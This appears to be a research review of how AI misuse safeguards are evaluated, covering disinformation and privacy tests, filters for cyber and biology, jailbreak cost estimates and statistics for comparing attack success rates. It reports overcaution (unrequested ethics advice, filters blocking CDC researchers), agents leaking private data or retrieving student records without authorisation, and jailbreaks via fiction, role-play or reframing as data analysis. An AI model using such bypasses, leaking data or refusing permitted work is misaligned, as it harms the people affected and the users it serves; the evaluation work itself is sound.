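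Some claims can't be checked yet because they are predictions. Quelle and colleagues mention Russian campaigns claiming that Ukraine cannot win the war. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) found that disinformation requests succeeded at similar rates across countries and languages, but the content of the requests that models refused varied considerably from place to place.

A human or model judge may be unable to tell whether a claim is true, even when it can be checked. Kaneko and colleagues tested nine models on a mix of real news articles and fake versions the same models had written. The best, GPT-5, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 68.2, while guessing would give about 50.

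Evaluators have found several ways around this problem. Modi and colleagues used only health claims on which scientists have an established consensus. Kaneko and colleagues gave the model a real article and told it to contradict the facts, so any compliant answer is false. Quelle and colleagues tested whether models would promote claims that state media were spreading. They removed claims that a fact-checking model had rated true but kept those it couldn't verify. Some of the remaining claims may be true, so the results measure willingness to help a state campaign, not exactly willingness to lie.

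Kaneko and colleagues also found that compliance depends heavily on what the request calls the task. GPT-5 complied with 51.2% of instructions to rewrite an article with invented details. The rate dropped to 10.2% when the instruction also called the result fake news, and averaged 75.3% under five kinds of jailbreak. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 followed the same pattern. A developer who tested only requests containing the words "fake news" would badly underestimate how often these models comply with requests for misinformation.

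These rates count any fluent answer that isn't a refusal, so a silly article counts as much as a convincing one. Kaneko and colleagues scored harmfulness separately, from 0 to 4, using criteria such as how professional the article looks and how strongly it urges people to act. GPT-5 produced far more articles under jailbreaks than when the request openly asked for fake news, but their average harmfulness was lower, at 2.6 compared with 3.3.

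### Health disinformation on six platforms

In November 2025, Modi and colleagues tested six assistants through their public websites with the default safety settings. They used 90 prompts about six false claims, including that alkaline diets cure cancer and that genetically modified foods are a tool of population control. Thirty prompts asked directly, 30 had the assistant speak as a character, and 30 asked for fiction. Two researchers read every response and agreed on every rating. They counted a response as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

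| Platform (model) | Direct | Character | Fiction | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

On direct requests alone, Gemini appeared as safe as Claude and ChatGPT, while Grok did worst. Over all 90 prompts, Gemini did slightly worse than Grok.

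ChatGPT and Copilot ran closely related OpenAI models, yet ChatGPT produced no disinformation and Copilot produced it two-thirds of the time. The newer version may explain some of the gap, but the instructions and filters that each company adds may also contribute.

The zeros for Claude and ChatGPT are impressive but limited evidence. Even if the 90 prompts were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could be as high as 4%. Also, no attacker adapted the disguises after a refusal.

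The fiction results are the hardest to interpret. A reader might recognise some of the responses as stories, which would make them less dangerous than a fake article. Modi and colleagues argue that the fictional style matters because real health disinformation is often embedded in stories.

An earlier team had used the same direct prompts in 2023, so the results also show how the platforms changed. ChatGPT and Bard produced disinformation in 2023, but ChatGPT and Bard's successor, Gemini, produced none in 2025. Copilot refused every direct request in 2023 but complied with almost half in 2025. Claude refused all of them in both years.

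*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a more persistent attack, with four consecutive rounds of requests for false medical descriptions backed by references. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly everything requested. An OpenAI reasoning model on Copilot refused in only 15 of 50 cases.

### Political claims from state media

Quelle and colleagues work at pattrn.ai, a company that monitors state-backed media from Russia, Iran and China. Each week its software collects about a million articles and posts, extracts new claims and has a language model rate how much harm each would do if it were false and widely believed. The benchmark uses 50 high-harm claims a week. The claims are new, so models can't have learned to refuse these particular ones in training.

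For each claim, the evaluators asked for a social media post in four ways, from a bare request to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None of the prompts mentioned disinformation or where the claim came from. A judge model classified each response by whether it made the claim more harmful, preserved it, weakened it or left it out. A response counted as compliant if it preserved the claim or made it more harmful. The judge model's labels matched human labels on 92.3% of responses.

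Compliance in July 2026 ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The table shows seven of the 17 models, along with two control tests. One control used 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other used 50 well-documented statements critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests.

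| Model | Wrote a post on a state claim | Complied on state claims | Complied on uncontroversial facts | Complied on facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 45% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 64% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 67% | 96% | 18% |
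| Ministral 14B | 100% | 91% | 96% | 98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Ministral 14B both wrote a post almost every time, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have scored them the same. But GPT-5.6 Sol weakened the claim in 35% of responses and never made it worse, while Ministral 14B made it worse in 62%, usually by inventing details. The models had no web search, so they couldn't look up that week's claims, but GPT-5.6 Sol questioned the claim in 63% of its responses and Claude Opus 5 did so in 81%.

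Low compliance can also come from a general reluctance to write about politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied on only 70% of the uncontroversial facts because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge treated as weakening the claim. GPT-5.4 Mini, by contrast, complied on 96% of the uncontroversial facts and 34% of the state claims, the widest gap of any model in the control tests.

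In the control test, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided criticising China. The provider's filter blocked 55 of Kimi's 200 prompts before the model could answer. Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship partly explains the two companies' low compliance on state claims. The control doesn't establish this, because claims promoted by Russian, Iranian and Chinese state media would rarely criticise China. It shows that a filter exists, but not how often the filter affected the main test.

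The bare request worked best on average, and a request to rewrite the claim worked worst. In the health test, by contrast, only the disguised requests worked on Gemini. Claims about health and about a war may trigger different safeguards, but the two studies also used different models, wording and scoring rules. All prompts in both studies were in English.

### What a privacy violation can mean

The word "privacy" covers harms that have little in common:

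- A model may reveal personal data that it memorised in training.
- It may leak data that someone gave it for a task, such as a client's file.
- It may help a user to identify, locate or monitor another person.

Only the last is clearly misuse by the user. A leak during an ordinary task is closer to the unprompted falsehood, because nobody asked for it. Yet *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* puts all of these in one category, with subcategories for leaks of personal data, exposure of health or biometric data, doxxing and tracking, misuse of surveillance, and leaks of training data. None of the five was among the 15 subcategories with the highest pooled success rates. But an evaluator who reads only a model's text replies can't learn much about how the model would handle a mailbox full of other people's messages.

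Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who receives the information, whom it concerns and why they want it. The standard account is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

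*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that define a flow of information: sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle, meaning the terms on which someone shared it. Suppose an employee tells her manager about an illness to arrange time off. If the manager reports this to payroll as a period of sick leave, the flow is probably fine. If he tells a colleague who wants her job, the sender and subject are the same, but the recipient and purpose are wrong.

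An assistant often can't tell whether a request for personal information is appropriate. It knows what information the user wants and about whom, but usually has only the user's word for who is asking and why. Someone who requests a woman's new address may be her lawyer or the ex-husband she moved to avoid.

### Agents that leak what they are given

Contextual integrity is easier to test when the evaluator invents the whole setting. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 936 office tasks using simulated email, calendars, documents and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to use the recruiter's files to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included details from the candidate's background check, which the manager didn't need.

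Each task has a list of facts that the agent must not share and a list of facts sufficient to complete the job. The agents never saw either list. A language model judged each potential protected fact from three points of view, ranging from very strict about privacy to fairly relaxed, and the researchers kept a fact only if the model judged sharing it to be wrong from all three. A model also checked each case against a privacy law. This filtering leaves out disputed cases, so the results are about clear violations.

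| Model | Agent software | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

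These rates are much higher than an office would see in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues wrote the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a message that readers can understand without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, although filtering with a different agent might have changed the ranking too.

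Claude Opus 5's leak rate differed by 11 percentage points depending on the software around the model. In Claude Code, it leaked at least once on 46% of tasks over five runs. That figure would have been 86% if every task had carried the same 32.5% risk on each run, so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks.

Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and software, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A privacy test based on card numbers would therefore make the same agents look far safer than one based on booking details. Agents could leak less and still complete their tasks. Almost all of them completed at least 95% of the tasks, including Claude Opus 5, which leaked much less than most.

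*CI-Work* (2026) tested nine older models on similar workplace tasks and found violation rates from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3.

Tests without tools can miss privacy failures that involve an action. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), all five models refused a chat request to pull a student's academic history and email it to a personal address, bypassing the usual access procedure. In another test, a model with a records tool told the user that no authorisation note was necessary and retrieved a student's private details twice. The two requests weren't identical, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. But the model's written reply contained no personal data, and a judge who read only that reply would have missed the violation.

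### Finding and profiling people

All the people in Guo and colleagues' tasks are invented, so nobody is harmed if an agent leaks their details, and the evaluator knows exactly what is private. But an invented person has left no traces on the internet, so testing whether an assistant can find one doesn't measure how much help a stalker would get. The search will fail even if the assistant fully complies, and a careless judge may record the empty result as a refusal. The model may also infer from obvious placeholder names and numbers that nothing is at stake.

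Chen and colleagues asked the assistants about real people who had agreed to take part. For the first group, 30 computer scientists, they gave each assistant only a person's name and employer. Without web search, refusal rates ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V3 to 97% for Qwen3 Coder. The answers contained almost no correct information, and for four of the five models, none of the supposed facts was correct. A judge that counted every answer as a privacy violation would have given DeepSeek V3 a success rate of 100%, even though its answers were made up.

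With web search, the same four models never refused. GPT-4o's facts were now 71% correct, while the other three stayed below 9%. Chen and colleagues interpret the lack of refusals as a sign that commercial models lack safeguards against such requests. That is plausible, but some of the earlier refusals may have been models declining to guess. If so, search gave them something to report without making them less careful.

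The researchers also built an agent that searches and combines public information over many steps. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than three dollars. Human experts found about 15 facts in a similar time, all correct. Google's own research agent, also running Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests. The model refused only one of them inside the researchers' agent, so someone with API access could avoid the protection in Google's product.

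Academics have unusually detailed public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. For one volunteer, the agent worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a likely income bracket, none of which appeared in any single source. Some volunteers used the results to get information about themselves taken down, but the same request would also help a stalker. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may refuse more often or find more.

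*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether agents would match anonymous records to named people. Claude 4.5 almost never refused and usually succeeded. GPT-5 refused up to 25% of the time on one type of clue. OpenAI's o4-mini also rarely refused, but it made fewer correct matches because it was worse at the task. Someone looking only at its success rate could mistake this for caution. When the request presented the work as ordinary data analysis, no agent refused.

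Refusals may not prevent this kind of misuse. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) linked pseudonymous accounts to real identities, and doubts that AI companies could reliably block the method, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking. A company would have to recognise the purpose of the whole sequence. These studies cover only identifying and profiling people. Monitoring someone over weeks would require repeated requests, which might give a company more chances to notice.

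### Borderline requests under two policies

Reasonable misinformation policies can treat the same request differently. For example, a hypothetical truth policy bans presenting a false claim as fact without a correction, while a hypothetical deception policy bans material meant to mislead the public about who is speaking or why.

| Request | Truth policy | Deception policy |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided speech for a school debate, arguing that a vaccine causes autism | Violation, because the claim is false and uncorrected | Allowed, because the audience knows that debaters argue the side they are given |
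| Fifty posts by imaginary citizens, each predicting that their country will lose a war | Allowed, because a prediction isn't a false statement of fact | Violation, because the citizens don't exist |

Two invented privacy policies differ in a similar way. The secrecy policy bans disclosing personal information that isn't already public, while the context policy bans moving or combining personal information in ways the person it describes wouldn't expect.

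| Request | Secrecy policy | Context policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything public about someone the user is meeting for a first date, including where they spend their weekends | Allowed, because each fact is already public | Violation, because the person didn't publish those facts to be tracked |
| A summary of an elderly father's hospital letter, for a brother who shares in his care | Violation, because medical details are private | Allowed, because relatives who care for someone normally share such news |

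An assistant that complied with all four requests would have a 50% attack success rate in each category under any of these policies, but the successful attacks would be different requests under each policy. If its developer trained it to follow the truth policy perfectly, it would refuse the debate speech and write the fifty posts. An evaluator using the deception policy would then count the refusal as over-refusal and the posts as a successful attack.

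## Why some categories are better protected

AI companies build extra safeguards for a few kinds of misuse, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. For most other harms, they rely more on the model's own training. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk Davies gave around the time of GPT-5, gives a rough idea of how much difference the extra safeguards can make. A team at Britain's AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests.

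### Safeguards for selected harms

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. A company can aim any of them at a particular harm. If it trains a model on thousands of refusals about nerve agents and a few dozen about fake reviews, the model will probably refuse requests about nerve agents more reliably.

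Filters and access rules can make protection differ even more between categories. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as a single model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply to use Mythos, whose safeguards are looser, mainly in those two domains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the safeguards are the only difference between them. If an identical test of hacking requests gave a success rate of 1% on Fable and 30% on Mythos, the safeguards would account for the gap.

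The cyber filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1. A detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags any conversation related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block them. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful conversations and on attacks generated by its automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks for AI agents.

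When the cyber filter blocks Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces and may still answer the request. The filter therefore mainly keeps attackers from using Fable's additional skill. In Franco's tests, many attempts on Fable 5 got no reply, but some might have got a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 on an interface with this fallback.

The filters cover much legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they redirect penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to the company's Opus models. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders. Questions about life sciences research and development also go to an Opus model.

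Such broad filters sometimes block important work. The Next Web reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic specifies that the 85% applies to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so blocks on advanced research may have changed much less. The following month, Anthropic said that users of its coding tool should see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filter. A company can make changes like these without retraining the model, so an unchanged model's results in a category can go out of date.

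Safeguards also differ for vetted users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists a version of Mythos with looser biology safeguards but leaves the others in place. A similar programme covers cybersecurity. An evaluator using an approved biology account could therefore record a much higher success rate for biology than one using a public account, but the usual rates for other categories.

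Success rates barely reflect the effect of monitoring. A company that notices a run of suspicious requests can close the account or investigate its owner, which may prevent a crime. But a judge who reads only the individual replies will give the model the same score with or without monitoring.

### What Anthropic reports by category

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. For single requests, which ask for harmful help directly and don't use jailbreaks, it reports the harmless response rate, the share of replies that didn't help with the requested harm. For conversations, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, and the card reports how often the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

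The table shows some of Fable 5.1's results, first through the API and then with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai.

| Test | API, no standing instructions | With Claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, all 16 areas | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single requests, child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% |
| Conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |

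The instructions cut the share of harmful replies to single requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. They also made a large difference in the child-safety conversations, although the 84% figure has a margin of error of six points. A business that builds a product on the API and writes poor instructions could get much worse results than Anthropic's website.

Anthropic ran all these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results don't reflect the filters that distinguish Fable from Mythos. They also suggest that the underlying model isn't especially well protected against biological misuse. In API conversations about biological weapons, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5, and Anthropic says that the standing instructions and the production safeguards both helped close the gap.

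Readers can't use the card to rank the 16 areas. The main table for single requests gives only an overall rate, and only a few areas, such as child safety, have separate tables. Conversation results cover more areas, but each area has its own scoring rules, and Anthropic warns that the scores "should not be compared across categories". For cybersecurity, Anthropic also reports how many harmful examples the filter catches, which for Fable 5.1 is essentially all of them. That figure measures only the filter, not how often the model would help if the filter missed something.

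System cards are also difficult to compare over time because the categories change. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes from previous cards. Anthropic added a category for illegal drugs, separated eating disorders from suicide and self-harm, and merged two child-safety tests into one.

### Outside tests of the most protected domains

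*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", which it defines as a way around a model's safeguards that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models to look for universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Its estimates assume that the attacker uses the same tools.

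| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every domain tested, or $24 for cyber alone |

The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, and the requests are unlikely to explain the difference because all four models faced the same attacks. The $14,000 estimate is less certain than the $58 one because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models and could estimate only a minimum.

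An expert attacker might also get further with fewer resources. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test left out attacks that adapt after each refusal because it was meant as a minimum standard. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would not meet the definition, though it would be extremely useful to a criminal. The leaderboard doesn't test phishing, misinformation or privacy violations, so it can't show how much less protection those categories get.

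In a separate test two months earlier, FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, had almost no resistance to jailbreaks. The model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The three attacks took between 15 and 150 minutes of work, and the fastest was already public. The jailbroken model's answers were nearly as good as usual.

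A baseline test alone would have given DeepSeek-V4-Pro a perfect score. The model had evidently learned to refuse in all these domains, but nothing else stopped the attacker once the refusals failed. DeepSeek could still add filters to its own API, but it can't recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded.

More recent results come from the security company Gray Swan, which tests models with single prompts and conversations and keeps its requests private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed these success rates per attempt in early December 2026:

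| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. The biology requests may have been harder to refuse, so this result doesn't show that the developers neglected biology. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all three received the same test. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemistry and twice as high for biology.

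Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying could succeed. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about 50 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success at a 1.4% rate, and 11 would be enough at 6.2%.

Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers produced an exploit, but a less capable model supplied the crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, but this is a prediction, and an attacker could still get an exploit by using both models.

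Press reports of such tests need careful reading. The Next Web reported that Cisco had bypassed 15 models' safeguards on biological weapons, with success rates from 8% to 88%. Those figures match the range that Conley and Chang published for conversations about all kinds of harm (7.89% to 88.30%), so they probably aren't specific to biological weapons.

The AI Security Institute's experience suggests that strong protection makes a model harder, but not impossible, to break. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The institute broke the first in about ten minutes with a known attack, while the second took more than seven hours. Different companies' latest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours. At the time of the talk, the institute had broken every model it had tried.

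### Whether developers protect the gravest harms most

These differences may exist because companies put the most work into preventing the gravest harms. A biological weapon could kill thousands of people, and a cyberattack could shut down a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic has built dedicated filters for these domains, where the institute's team had to work for hours instead of minutes.

Franco's tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 support part of this explanation. Both models faced the same objectives, attacks and judges, but Fable 5 had heavier cyber safeguards. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, successful attacks fell by 96% in cybersecurity (from 83 to 3), 50% in child safety and 19% in the category that includes misinformation. The drop would probably have been more even if Fable 5 were just more cautious in general.

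Child safety is the main problem for the explanation. The sexual abuse of children is a serious harm, yet child safety was Fable 5's weakest category in those tests. Anthropic had not ignored the category. In the company's own tests, Fable 5 gave harmless replies to all single-turn child-safety requests and behaved appropriately in 88% of conversations through the API. The model had learned to refuse plain requests, but its refusals were less reliable under pressure.

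Some of those failures may be less serious than they sound. Anthropic says that in some conversations Mythos 5.1 gave specific details about grooming tactics after the user claimed a protective or academic purpose. It argues that these details wouldn't help an abuser much because books on protecting children already contain them. An outside judge could reasonably count the same reply as a success for the attacker. Only reading Franco's confirmed cases would show how many are like this.

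The level of protection seems to depend on what the model adds to an attacker's abilities as much as on the severity of the harm. Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, and Anthropic gave it lighter cyber safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, even though the potential harm was the same. The fallback from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 follows the same logic. This would also explain why phishing gets less attention than exploit writing, since almost any current model can write a convincing email.

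Davies attributes the large improvements in robustness to targeted investment by companies, such as separate filters and additional training. Concern about what a model can do doesn't make it more secure by itself. More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, where a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

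Political pressure may influence where that investment goes. Anthropic brought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Franco's June results came before the classifier, so it can't explain Fable 5's low cyber rate in them. But it shows that a company may strengthen a filter because a government has objected to a particular failure, however the company itself ranks harms. Anthropic also developed its access programme for biologists with the US government.

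Companies may also find it easier to protect a category when the line between acceptable and harmful requests is clear. This fits Anthropic's results for plain requests. Fable 5.1 had almost no failures on child safety, where the worst requests have no innocent purpose. Illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, because the model often declined the explicit request but then gave related safety advice, some of it detailed enough to count as harmful. But a clear line can't explain why child safety did so badly under attack.

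Dual use explains Fable 5's results even less well. Cybersecurity and biology are full of dual-use requests, so they should be among the weakest categories if dual use determined protection, but misuse attempts in both have low success rates. Anthropic achieves this by turning away many honest users, which it would be less willing to do for essays or business emails.

Scoring rules and weaker test requests explain some differences, such as HarmBench's low copyright rate. But these effects should shift every model's results in roughly the same direction, so they can't easily explain why weapons were the safest domain in FORTRESS for Claude Opus 4 and the riskiest for the Llama models.

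Comparing Fable and Mythos 5.2 could separate these explanations, because the two models have identical weights. An evaluator with access to both could give them the same cyber, biology, child-safety and misinformation objectives. If Mythos was as weak on cyber requests as on misinformation, while Fable was far stronger on cyber requests, the filters would account for most of the difference between categories. If Mythos was also much stronger on cyber requests than on misinformation, the cause would have to be its training, the choice of objectives or the way the judges scored the replies.

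## What comparisons between models can show

Unlike Fable and Mythos 5.2, the models people choose between usually come from different companies and have often been given different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for drawing conclusions about safety from attack success rates. The quantities compared must be the same kind of thing, which they call conceptual coherence. The measurements must also be valid, meaning the test measures those quantities.

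They explain this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The new treatment clearly did better in that trial. But doctors want to know how future patients will do, so the percentages matter as estimates of something beyond the trial. Attack success rates are estimates too, and Chouldechova and colleagues define what they estimate with a threat model that has three parts:

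- **Success criteria (*s*):** an ideal rule that returns 1 if a response is a real success for the attacker and 0 if it isn't.
- **Goal distribution (𝒟):** the range of harmful objectives that matter, and how common each one is.
- **Conditions (𝒞):** the attacker's access, resources and constraints.

With one attempt per objective, the true probability of success is

α = Pr[*s*(*r*, *x*) = 1]

where *x* is an objective drawn from 𝒟 and *r* is the model's response to the attack under conditions 𝒞. A real test replaces the ideal rule with a judge, and the distribution with a list of perhaps a few hundred objectives.

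A comparison of two rates is coherent if all three parts match, apart from whatever the evaluator wants to compare. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate is incoherent because the two attackers had different numbers of chances. A list of political questions that mostly break no policy lacks validity because it doesn't represent the requests it is supposed to cover. The definition of success also has to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an evaluator could define bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", measure it perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

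### Three claims about two models

The claim that model A is safer than model B is the easiest to test. The evaluator can give both models the same objectives, attack budget and judge, so that only the model changes. If the attack adapts to each reply, the models will receive different prompts, but the evaluator can still hold the attacker's method and budget constant. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same tools because there was no such common standard. Earlier results could show that a model had improved but not how it compared with its competitors.

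It is much harder to show that model A is weaker on malware than on privacy. The objectives differ between the two categories, and so do the standard for success and the judge's errors. A higher attack success rate on malware may mean only that the evaluator wrote malware requests that were harder to refuse.

A single category name, such as "phishing", can cover prompts that test different safeguards. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber filters to block phishing that delivers malware, but not scams or social engineering with no malware or other cyber context. A phishing category would therefore test those filters directly if it were full of emails with infected attachments, but barely test them if it were full of fake bank emails.

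The claim that A and B have different weak categories falls between the other two in difficulty. Both models get the same malware objectives and the same privacy objectives, so a difference in difficulty between the categories affects both models. Suppose the evaluator then replaces the malware objectives with ones that are harder to refuse, which multiplies each model's odds of failing by four. (A failure rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so four times those odds is 1 to 1, or 50%.)

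| Attack success rate | Malware, first set | Malware, harder set | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 31% | 20% |

With the first set, A does worst on malware and B does worst on privacy. With the harder set, both models do worst on malware. With both sets, A does worse than B on malware and better on privacy. This finding is more reliable than a claim about each model's weakest category, because it compares the models within each category and doesn't require comparing malware with privacy.

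The size of the difference also depends on the scale. Suppose model A fails on 6% of malware objectives and 20% of privacy objectives, while model B fails on 50% and 80%. B has the larger gap in percentage points (30 against 14). But for both models, the odds of failure are about four times as high for privacy as for malware, so on that scale they are about equally uneven. If each model beats the other in one category, the reversal appears on both scales.

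### Small samples and many comparisons

Even a well-designed comparison can't show much with a handful of attempts. Suppose three out of five attacks succeed. The observed rate is 60%, and a simple textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 103%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

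Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in five attempts, the interval for the true rate is about 23% to 88%. Most categories in Cisco's conversation tests had about five attacks per model.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56–64% |

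These intervals assume that attempts are independent. If the 500 attempts were ten versions each of 50 requests, the result would be less precise than shown in the last row.

Comparisons between the safest models need even larger samples, because their failures are rare. If one model's true failure rate is 2% and another's is 4%, the evaluator needs roughly 1,140 objectives per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. In a category of 50 objectives, the first model would fail once and the second twice, on average.

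Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. With two models and ten categories, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if the models are equally safe in every category. Gray Swan lists 54 models on its benchmark for chemical misuse, which makes 1,431 possible pairs. If all 54 were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 72 false alarms on average.

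The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the ten category tests would then need to meet a 0.5% threshold. This prevents most false alarms, but the tests also miss more real differences. An evaluator who already suspects a particular weakness can avoid this problem by naming the weakness in advance and testing for it on new objectives.

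### The same objectives and several judges

Giving every model the same objectives also makes a test more sensitive to differences between them. Suppose A fails on 20 out of 100 objectives and B on 30. If each model had been tested on a separate random set of objectives, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. But suppose they were tested on the same objectives, and both failed on 18, only A on two and only B on twelve. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as two to twelve would occur only about 1% of the time. The failure counts are the same in both cases, but sharing objectives lets the evaluator ignore those on which the models behaved alike.

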